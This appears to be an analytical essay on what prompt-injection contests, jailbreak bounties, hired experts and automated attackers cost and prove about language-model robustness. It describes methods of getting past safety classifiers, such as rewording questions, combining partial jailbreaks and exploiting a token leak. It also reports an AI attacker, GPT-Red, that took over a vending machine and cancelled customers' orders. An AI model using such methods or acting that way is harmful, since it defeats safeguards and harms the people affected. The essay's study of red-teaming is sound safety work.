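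TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic has replaced the old benchmark with a newer one, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 widely effective attacks. It seems to come from a later contest than the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, because participants attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not among their 13 models. The system card for Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives these results:

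| Model | Successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The newer benchmark still clearly separates developers, and it separates the three versions of GPT-5.6 from one another. But it already barely separates the top models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by about a sixth of one scenario out of 28. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't comparable with the others, because some of the attacks came from people who were attacking that model. This overlap matters most for robust models. On Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, the 44 attacks collected against Opus 4.5 itself accounted for at least a third of its failures.

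Other attacks can reverse the order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests, the average attack success rate was 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna did best in these tests, although it was clearly the worst of the three on the contest attacks. The tests count success differently and use different settings, so both orders could be right. But a buyer who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of how these models compare in general.

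Mythos 5 shows even more clearly that a model can do well on a contest benchmark and poorly in other tests. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But in Anthropic's browser tests with the outer safeguards off, attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and in 71 of 129 environments. Attacks on Sonnet 5, which ranks below Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, succeeded in less than 1% of browser attempts. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of these attacks worked on either model.

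A model that resists old attacks can thus still be seriously vulnerable to new ones. Opus 4.8 held out well against the 2025 benchmark, but new attacks by the same professional red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts when it had no outer safeguards. Gray Swan's standard automated attacker, Shade, failed to break Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks, so the company trained a stronger one. Given 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. It had practised on those scenarios against earlier models, an advantage that most real attackers lack. Schneier similarly says of Opus 5's results that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

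### Whether training on contest attacks helps against new ones

Developers can train on contest data, which is one reason to share it with them. Falling scores on a contest's own benchmark can't show whether this training makes models safer in general, because the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. Anthropic was one of the sponsors of the 2025 challenge, so its models' low scores on the resulting benchmark may reflect overfitting.

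In a proper test of the effect of contest data, developers would train one copy of a model on contest attacks and another on an equal amount of different injection data. New attackers would then try to break both without knowing which was which. None of the results discussed here isolates the effect in this way, though several are relevant.

The most direct evidence that collected attacks help stop new ones comes from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest. The organisers used first-phase data to strengthen their defences, and none of the new attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase got past the combined defences. But the organisers changed several defences at once, which makes the data's contribution hard to isolate, and they improved the protection around the model rather than training the model itself.

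In Anthropic's browser tests, a newer model resisted attacks better on material kept out of its training. Across the same 129 environments, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. However, red-teamers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so new ones aimed at Opus 5 might succeed more often. Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to contest data.

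OpenAI's results suggest that training against one source of attacks may give limited protection against another. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training. Yet on the contest-based benchmark of indirect attacks, Sol scored 20.0%, almost the same as the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This is a reason not to treat a very low failure rate against the training attacker as a measure of resistance to human attackers. It doesn't prove that the training failed to carry over, because the two tests use different kinds of attack.

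Meta's SecAlign 70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was also a target in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The benchmark includes 217 successful attacks against it, more than against Grok 4 or any Claude or GPT model, even though SecAlign couldn't process images and so missed the computer-use scenarios. Its training, which didn't use data from this contest, may well have helped, but the contest didn't include the same model without that training for comparison. The result shows only that a model specially trained against injection can still be easy for a motivated crowd to break.

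## What a bounty on a single model shows

A contest produces thousands of successful attacks, but a bounty on a single model may produce none. Developers cite an unclaimed prize as evidence that a safeguard works. Whether it is good evidence depends on who tried, how hard they tried and what they would have done with a successful attack.

Anthropic offered such a bounty in 2024 for its constitutional classifiers, separate models that check users' messages to Claude and its replies, and block forbidden content. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that got past the classifiers and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered. An answer counted if its score on a checklist of key details was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

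Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, of whom 183 were active. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about hours worked.

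### The argument from an unclaimed prize

If a capable attacker could break the system with reasonable effort, the argument goes, somebody would have done so and claimed the money. Nobody did, so the system is probably hard to break. This needs four premises:

1. Able people tried.
2. The reward was worth their time.
3. Anyone who succeeded would have reported it.
4. The prize terms match the danger.

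Anthropic's participants included university researchers and experienced red-teaming contractors, so some able people tried. But more than half of those invited never became active, which required only 15 queries and three blocks by the classifiers. Anthropic also selected people for their ethical judgment, which is sensible for a programme about weapons but excludes the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Free access to a model can attract people with no interest in the prize, so when Anthropic counted queries in later bounties, it left out users whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less.

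The $95,000 reward works out at about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval. Experienced testers could presumably earn more elsewhere. A prize that only the first finder can win may be even less attractive. The only universal jailbreak found against one later Anthropic system took 100 hours. Someone who expects to spend that long for a 5% chance of winning $25,000 would earn $12.50 an hour on average. Some people attack models out of interest or for reputation, so low pay doesn't prove that nobody tried hard. But Sharma and colleagues concede that participants could collect their money as soon as they got answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

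Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may also prefer to use, sell or publish it. Reporting it lowers its value, because the developer will try to block it. Confidentiality terms may put off researchers who want public credit. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the company's current standing bounty, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak but bars participants from disclosing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Organisers can search the bounty's logs for successes that participants didn't report, but they can't see attacks that someone developed on another account.

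Willison (2025) objected early to the prize terms, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues required a universal jailbreak because a non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with many separate steps. That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the worst case, but attackers can also combine partial ones. Four reports answered even the hardest of the ten questions at half detail, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Anyone with all 113 reports could therefore have obtained an answer to every question, although no single report met the prize terms.

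Those answers may have been less useful than their scores suggest. In the most serious reports, participants often reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or got very long replies that covered more of the checklist because of their length.

Prize terms can also exclude a real failure. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered that an implementation error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens of a reply after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report, because the classifiers had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but a criminal could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

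### How much zero successes can rule out

Even if all four premises hold, an unclaimed prize shows only that success is rare, and simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the rate. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no successes just 5% of the time:

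(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is close to −3. So

p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 independent attacks on a model all fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The limit applies only to attackers like those who tried.

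Choosing n is harder than applying the formula, because hours aren't attempts and messages in the same conversation aren't independent. Different people are probably the nearest thing to independent trials. With 183 active participants and no universal jailbreak, the upper limit on the share of similar people who would find one, given similar time, is about 1.6%. That is a weak guarantee, because at that rate about 16 of every 1,000 such people would be expected to succeed.

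If the chance of a discovery is the same every hour, 4,720 hours without one rule out a rate above roughly one per 1,600 hours. At the low end of the estimate, 3,242 hours, the limit is about one per 1,100 hours. A determined group could put in that many hours within weeks.

### A public demonstration that people beat

The system in the 2024 bounty was too strict to release, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack what was apparently an improved version. The challenge had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that shares the paper's main title, reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

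If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported an unclaimed prize. It had announced the money only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The timing doesn't show whether the attacks took more than five days to develop or the money attracted better attackers. Anthropic paid the two prizes to different participants and also rewarded the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000.

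Anthropic judged only one of the four attacks universal. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions but did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The week's count of successes is one, two or four, depending on how the organiser defines success.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the task. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%, well below the 1.6% limit from the earlier bounty, so the demonstration doesn't contradict the earlier result. But Anthropic counted only people who passed at least one question. Counting all 13,960 users who tried the demonstration would make success look about 40 times rarer.

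Anthropic points out that its demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and then fix the weakness. That would help against clumsy attackers, but less against someone who perfects an attack before using it on the product.

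### Later bounties and an attack from outside

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new programme on Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. The announcement gives no results, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe red teaming of classifiers that protected both models, presumably in the same programmes. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

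| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: checks questions and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier: reads each reply together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage: a cheap classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production: a check on the model's internal activity replaces the cheap classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

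Participants found about one universal jailbreak per 174,000 queries against the last-generation system. If the production system were equally weak and queries were independent, there would still be about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The unclaimed prize is therefore poor evidence that the production system is better than the last-generation one.

The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.7 of them, with about a 12% chance of producing no more than one. Cunningham and colleagues had also made the later bounties a harder test of the classifiers by offering rewards of up to $35,000 and providing sample questions with their scoring checklists. Both changes should have made attacks easier, which makes the low count more impressive. But the organisers also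 replaced four of the eight questions, and nobody knows whether the new ones were harder.

The result for the two-stage system looks much stronger. A system as weak as the last-generation one would have had about a 4% chance of going through 569,000 queries without a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about one in 190,000 queries.

Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though it took considerable effort and automated tools. The unclaimed prize was good evidence about the bounty's participants, but treating it as evidence about every attacker would have been misleading. The difference matters for weapons of mass destruction, because a well-funded group could also hire experts and build tools.

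### OpenAI's private biology bounty

OpenAI has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks on biological questions since 2025. It began with ChatGPT agent and then offered similar terms for its next model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts.

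OpenAI's April 2026 terms for GPT-5.5 reduced the challenge to five questions without changing the top reward. A single prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation, and only attacks in Codex Desktop, one of the products that run the model, counted. The terms dropped the earlier $10,000 prize for using several prompts, although OpenAI could pay for partial successes at its discretion. An attacker has no reason to use only one prompt, so the earlier prize covered a real danger that the top reward leaves out.

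In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme ongoing and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had claimed the earlier prize. It might have doubled the reward because nobody had won it, because somebody had and it wanted more reports, or because it was worried about a more capable model, but the increase alone isn't evidence for any of these.

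Neither the April terms nor the July announcement gives the number of participants, their hours or their attempts, so outsiders have no n for the rule of three. They also can't argue from an unclaimed prize, because they don't know whether anyone has claimed it. The non-disclosure agreement stops participants from supplying the missing information.

There is a good case for keeping working jailbreaks about biological weapons secret, but developers can still publish the total numbers of queries, hours and successes, which would give a criminal very little help. Anthropic's programmes also bind participants to confidentiality, yet its researchers have published these totals for several of them.

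### What counts as a flaw

All these bounties fix the questions in advance. At DEF CON in August 2024, organisers ran a more open one on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. A participant therefore had to show that OLMo, or the filter that screened its conversations, did not behave as documented. The organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could satisfy, so the successful reports were expected and do not measure how robust OLMo was.

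Most participants began as they would with ordinary software, by submitting a single prompt that produced a harmful answer. The judges sent most reports back. A language model that varies its replies will sometimes fail, and one bad reply may fall within the failure rate the developer has already disclosed. McGregor and colleagues wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, where the model fails across a whole class of inputs more often than its documentation implies.

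This frustrated participants, so during the first day the organisers introduced $50 payments for interesting single failures and kept the $500 payments for systematic ones. People could then mass-produce small jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of that day the judges had stopped paying for those. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the later change, but stayed and learned to build a broader case. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend giving single failures some limited recognition.

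The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't show only the failures. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. A claim about how often a model fails needs this kind of record, which a report with a single striking example lacks.

Many reports reflected a mistake in how the organisers had connected the filter to the model. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants didn't know about it. As with the 128 extra tokens in Anthropic's bounty, people found a weakness in the assembled system that testing its parts separately could have missed.

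When flaws are defined by documentation, a developer can have fewer of them by promising less. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, although its documentation seemed to support that use. The organisers responded by changing the documentation to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users. It may help those who read the documentation, but the model still behaved the same way, and a later identical report would no longer have described a flaw. The organisers suggest that developers should also list the uses they have evidence for and treat all others as unsupported, which would at least make the limits clear in advance.

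### Bounties for ordinary software flaws

A conventional security flaw is usually easier to define than a jailbreak. If an outsider can read another customer's private data, an engineer can reproduce the problem, fix it and confirm that the method no longer works, so each report is useful whatever a lack of reports might mean. Jailbreaks are also harder to grade. Anthropic observed in 2026 that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It proposed a framework and invited researchers to report jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on its model Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners helping to develop a shared standard.

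Software flaws can also pay better. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses, including some for clear reports and for researchers with a good record, can bring the total to $172,000.

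That maximum is more than three times the $50,000 OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. Few flaws will earn it, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI considers jailbreaks less dangerous. But someone skilled enough to find both kinds of failure could reasonably choose software, where many flaws can earn money and a partial result may itself count as a bug. If enough people make that choice, a jailbreak prize could stay unclaimed because the best attackers are working on software.

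## What contests cost, compared with automated and hired testing

An unclaimed bounty costs its sponsor nothing in rewards, but a contest organiser usually pays out the whole prize pool however well the models resist attack. Dividing that pool by the number of attacks gives a rough price for the data. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, or about $0.10 per attempt, $2.77 per success and $37 for each attack in the benchmark. For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which had a $40,000 pool, the equivalent figures are about $0.15, $4.63 and $15. These figures include only prize money, so they understate the full cost of both contests.

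The cost of a benchmark attack depends largely on how many successful attacks the organisers keep. Dziemian and colleagues kept about 31% of the successes in the later contest, while the 2025 organisers kept about 8%. As a result, a benchmark attack cost less than half as much in the later contest, even though each success cost more. The 2025 pool also included the $10,000 for over-refusals, and without it each success cost about $2.60.

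### Why successes cost more as models improve

Suppose a pool of P dollars draws N attempts, and a share p of them succeed. Each attempt costs P/N, there are Np successes, and each success costs P/(Np). In words:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If the cost per attempt stays the same, halving the success rate doubles the cost of a success. At the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's $0.147 per attempt, the rule gives these prices:

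| Success rate | Attempts per success | Prize cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 12 | About $1.70 |
| 3.2% (whole contest) | 31 | $4.63 |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 200 | About $29 |
| 0.05% (a hypothetical model) | 2,000 | About $290 |

The table assigns an equal share of the prize money to every attempt. In practice, most attempts earn nothing, and a success on a robust model may pay no more than one on a weak model. Under the 2025 rules, successes on either counted the same, apart from the first-break prizes. The $29 figure for Opus 4.5 therefore puts a dollar value on the effort behind each success, and nobody was paid that amount for breaking the model.

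In 2025, participants put more effort into some of the most robust models than into weaker ones. Gray Swan counted 110,089 attempts and 1,613 successes on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, against 76,228 attempts and 4,951 successes on Llama 3.3 70B. At the 2025 price per attempt, each success cost about $6.50 on the Claude model and $1.50 on Llama. Because only one success counted per behaviour and model, participants moved on to the hard combinations once they had used up the easy ones. Without that limit, the same money would probably have bought more attacks on weak models.

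The cost per successful attempt rose by two-thirds between the two contests, mostly because entrants in the later contest made fewer attempts each for about the same prize money per person. Greater robustness explains little of the increase, since the overall success rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.2%.

### What the prizes leave out

Every attempt also uses a model, and an agent may call it several times before finishing its turn. If an average attempt in the 2025 challenge cost two cents in model fees, the 1.8 million attempts would have added $36,000. At ten cents, they would have added $180,000, more than the total prize money. Both prices are assumptions, and sponsors may have provided their own models for free.

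Analysis adds more model calls after the contest ends. For Dziemian and colleagues, the transfer experiment alone took about 39,000 runs.

Staff time may well cost more than the computing. If each of the Arena's 41 scenarios took one person a week to write and test, they would have taken most of a working year in total and probably cost more than the $40,000 in prizes. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the appeals, and according to Gray Swan it also helped calibrate the automated judges and contributed funding. The institute's staff time was a public subsidy to the contest, in addition to that funding.

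Gray Swan's account of the 2025 results gives the prize pool but not the total budget, and the papers on the two contests don't give a total budget either. No organiser of a large contest appears to have published a full budget, so the true cost per success could be twice the prize cost or ten times the prize cost.

The cost figures also leave out participants' unpaid time. More than 1,800 entrants in the 2025 challenge received no money for their attacks. Lakera reports 45 million prompts and 25 years of combined playing time for Gandalf, which pays nobody. At an assumed $15 an hour, that time (about 219,000 hours) would be worth $3.3 million, or about seven cents per prompt, half the Arena's prize cost per attempt.

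The $3.3 million is an estimate of what the players' hours would have cost to buy, and it doesn't mean Lakera owes them that money. The average player spent about 13 minutes on a free game, and many presumably enjoyed it or learned something. But Lakera sells AI security, and its players produced data it would otherwise have had to pay for. Paid contests also benefit from unpaid work, though their losing entrants may have worked for weeks in the hope of a prize.

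### What hired experts cost

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear price for expert testing. Its defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to obey instructions in images. To test the defence, the researchers paid seven experienced red teamers about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, or $139 an hour. The red teamers attacked four models in AgentDojo's simulated bank and could see the models' replies and tool calls. They made 2,894 submissions, of which 386 succeeded, at a cost of about $7 per submission and $52 per success.

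A success from the experts therefore cost about 11 times as much as one from the Arena, but the comparison is unfair to the experts. Their fees covered all their time, including failed attempts, while the Arena's prizes covered only a small part of its participants' time. The experts also worked against a defence and on a narrower set of tasks.

The experts made about 20 submissions an hour, or one every three minutes. If Arena participants worked at the same pace, they spent about 13,600 hours on the contest and earned an average of less than $3 an hour. At the experts' pay rate, those hours would have cost $1.9 million. Many of the Arena's attempts were probably quick revisions, but even at one minute each, the average pay would be under $9 an hour. This suggests that the crowd is cheap mainly because its members go mostly unpaid for failed attempts, and not because they work more efficiently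 than professionals.

The Arena and the experts differed less in total expense per model than in price per success. The Arena's prizes averaged about $3,100 per model across 13 models, while the experts cost $5,000 per model. A developer that wants to test one defence before release could reasonably prefer the experts, because it can choose people with the right skills, tell them what to concentrate on and know how long they worked.

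### People who automate their attacks

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free collection of challenges run by the security company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a model to reveal a secret. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send prompts. The attempts date from February 2024 to March 2025, so "automated" here mostly means a person running a script, not an AI system that devises its own attacks.

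The researchers divided each user's work into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. They used speed and volume to label sessions as automated or manual, then used a classifier and two language models for the less obvious cases. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges where they automated any of their work, and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand.

The 22-percentage-point gap in success rates doesn't show how much automation would have helped the manual users. The labelling rules treated a session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and one of ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. The median user made only 18 attempts. People who write scripts are probably also more skilled and persistent than casual visitors. The advantage was small on the hardest challenge, which drew 55,201 attempts and where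 automated users succeeded 6% of the time and manual users 4%.

Successful manual attackers took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But Mulla and colleagues point out that people rarely write a program for something they can solve in a few minutes. The difference therefore partly reflects which challenges people chose to automate.

The number of attempts needed per success is harder to establish. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. Across 868 automated sessions, that would be about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. The average may come from a smaller group of sessions, but as printed it can't be used to calculate how many attempts an automated success took.

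Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and then use programs to test variations. This advice is sensible, but their results don't directly support it. Users who combined manual and automated sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Many users in the combined group may have turned to automation only after their manual attempts failed, which would make the combined approach look worse than it is.

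### What AI attackers cost

An AI attacker can be much cheaper per success than a contest. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates attacks on personal AI assistants, along with the files and web pages needed to test them. More than 30% of its cases worked, at under $0.10 per success.

| Source of attacks | What the figure covers | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
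| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Prizes only | $2.77 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Prizes only | $4.63 |
| Seven hired experts | Reported cost of the exercise | About $52 |
| AutoRedClaw | Automatic generation and testing | Under $0.10 |

The successes in the table weren't equally hard to achieve. Some of AutoRedClaw's cases start with harmful instructions already planted in the assistant's memory or configuration, and test only whether it follows them later. The Arena usually required an attack to get in, cause the harm and stay hidden from the user.

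Robust targets also make automated successes more expensive. If 30% of cases succeed at $0.10 per success, each case costs about $0.03. At a success rate of 0.5%, the same program would cost $6 per success. That is still less than the $29 of prize money per success on Opus 4.5, but the cost advantage would fall from about 46 times to five. This assumes the program could reach 0.5% on such a model, which these results don't establish.

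*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares the computing needs of four automated attackers, including the training that some of them require. The paper's own system uses 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, meaning 0.6 seconds on one AI chip, and the other three use between 2.9 and 14.5. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each attempt costs between 0.05 and 1.2 cents, compared with the Arena's 15 cents in prizes. Attacking a commercial model would add the developer's fees.

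OpenAI's GPT-Red, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) dates to 15 July 2026, has a very different cost structure. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant. OpenAI hasn't published the price, but each $1 million of training cost would pay the prizes for about 216,000 successes at the Arena's rate, 25 times as many as that contest produced.

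GPT-Red is therefore a sensible investment only for an organisation that needs very many attacks, as OpenAI does for training its models. After the initial investment, each further attack is presumably cheap. GPT-Red also far outperformed human red teamers in OpenAI's rebuilt version of the Arena, which is the strongest evidence against paying people just to find successful attacks. The Decoder reports that it worked outside simulations too, taking control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

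### Whether automated attacks are varied enough

A low price per successful attack is less attractive if the attacks all use the same idea. When OpenAI introduced an earlier method, it noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Rewarding only success encourages repetition in automated attackers, much as it does in contestants.

More training doesn't reliably make automated attacks more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the successful attacks from Qwen3-8B without attack training were on average slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, those that succeeded more often also tended to have more varied successful attacks, so an organiser doesn't always have to choose between success rate and variety.

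Damianakis and Psounis collect further examples. GPT-Red converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defending model. Another system, ASPIRE, succeeded 45.5% of the time when it only refined attacks that had already worked, and 40.0% when it only explored. But exploring found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for refining. If both cost the same to run, each distinct vulnerability cost less than a third as much to find by exploring.

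This affects training as well as measurement. In one study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, developers trained a model on automated attacks that mainly used two templates, and its failure rate on an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

AutoPI tries to produce varied attacks by working through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six broad classes. It writes at least one attack of each kind for every scenario and revises failed attacks using feedback from a judge. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it found working attacks for more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the other attackers exceeded 65%.

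Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's coverage of the six classes was 25% to 400% better than that of recent rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the tests. These percentages sound more dramatic than the underlying numbers, because with only six classes they would fit a result of five for AutoPI and one to four for the others.

People may still have an advantage in combining techniques. Each AutoPI attack uses only one kind of construction, while the average attempt in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena combined four of the strategies on its organisers' list. AutoPI's list of constructions is different, so the numbers don't measure the size of any advantage. Crowds also repeat themselves, as the Arena's 63 near-identical simulation attacks show. A fair price comparison would count the distinct methods found by crowds and by AI attackers, but none of these studies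 counts them for both.

### When a crowd is worth paying for

A contest is now hard to justify on price for routine retesting or for collecting large amounts of training data. A developer can run an automated attacker whenever it changes a model, without offering new prizes or waiting for entrants. A contest is even harder to justify for weak models, because cheap automated attacks already break those models often.

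A crowd is more useful for finding starting points that an automated search lacks. Chouldechova and colleagues consider manual red teaming critical for finding new kinds of attack, and quote Anthropic's view of it as a possible "precursor" to automated, quantitative tests. AutoPI's results suggest why good starting points matter. When it refined a strong existing attack, it succeeded in fewer attempts than when it worked through the whole list, though with fewer techniques. When it started from a weak attack, it did worse on both counts. A few original attacks from a contest could therefore be worth much more than the average price of $4.63, while thousands of copies would add very little.

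There is also a good case for having people test a model that its developer has trained against an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the automated attacker GPT-Red far better than it resisted attacks from a human contest, although the two tests used different kinds of attack. Hired experts or another organization's automated system could provide the second source of attacks instead of a contest.

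Outside evaluators can't use GPT-Red, which gives them another reason to hold a contest. A contest is also much better than a fixed set of old attacks for finding out whether a defence can fail at all. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), over 500 human participants together succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack set succeeded in none.

Hired experts seem the better choice for unreleased models and for work an organiser can't show the public. They may also investigate what they find more thoroughly than a program does. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found that the best professionals tended to dig further after discovering a weakness in a computer network. The AI agent ARTEMIS tended to report the weakness and move on, and once missed a more serious flaw as a result. ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour in model fees,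 while the average US salary for such testers is $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. But breaking into networks differs from manipulating a language model, so this is only weak evidence about who should attack AI agents.

It is unclear whether a crowd finds kinds of attack that the best automated systems miss. Zhang and colleagues used experts and two automated attackers on the same banking tasks, but their main results pool all successful attacks because they wanted to know how badly the defence could fail. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on an older model, but counted broken scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis labelled every attacker's successes with one list of techniques, but didn't include a human group. An evaluator could settle much of this by giving a crowd, a few experts and an automated attacker the same budget and the same current models, then counting how many distinct methods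 each found that the others missed.

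## Whether contests give evaluators grounds to be believed

An evaluator might hold an open contest even when an automated attacker would find more failures for less money, because people may be more willing to believe the result. Whether people do trust an evaluator more for having run an open contest is a separate question from whether they should, since a government can rely on a badly run contest or the public can ignore a good one.

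### Who relies on contest results

Government institutes have been the most involved in these contests. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored both of Gray Swan's large agent contests, and its staff co-wrote the papers on both, as well as Lakera's paper on the b3 benchmark. The institute also includes b3 in Inspect Evals, its public collection of tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, coordinated the judging of the earlier contest in 2025. CAISI helped to choose the methods for analysing the later contest and calls such competitions a "valuable tool" for assessing and improving the security of leading models.

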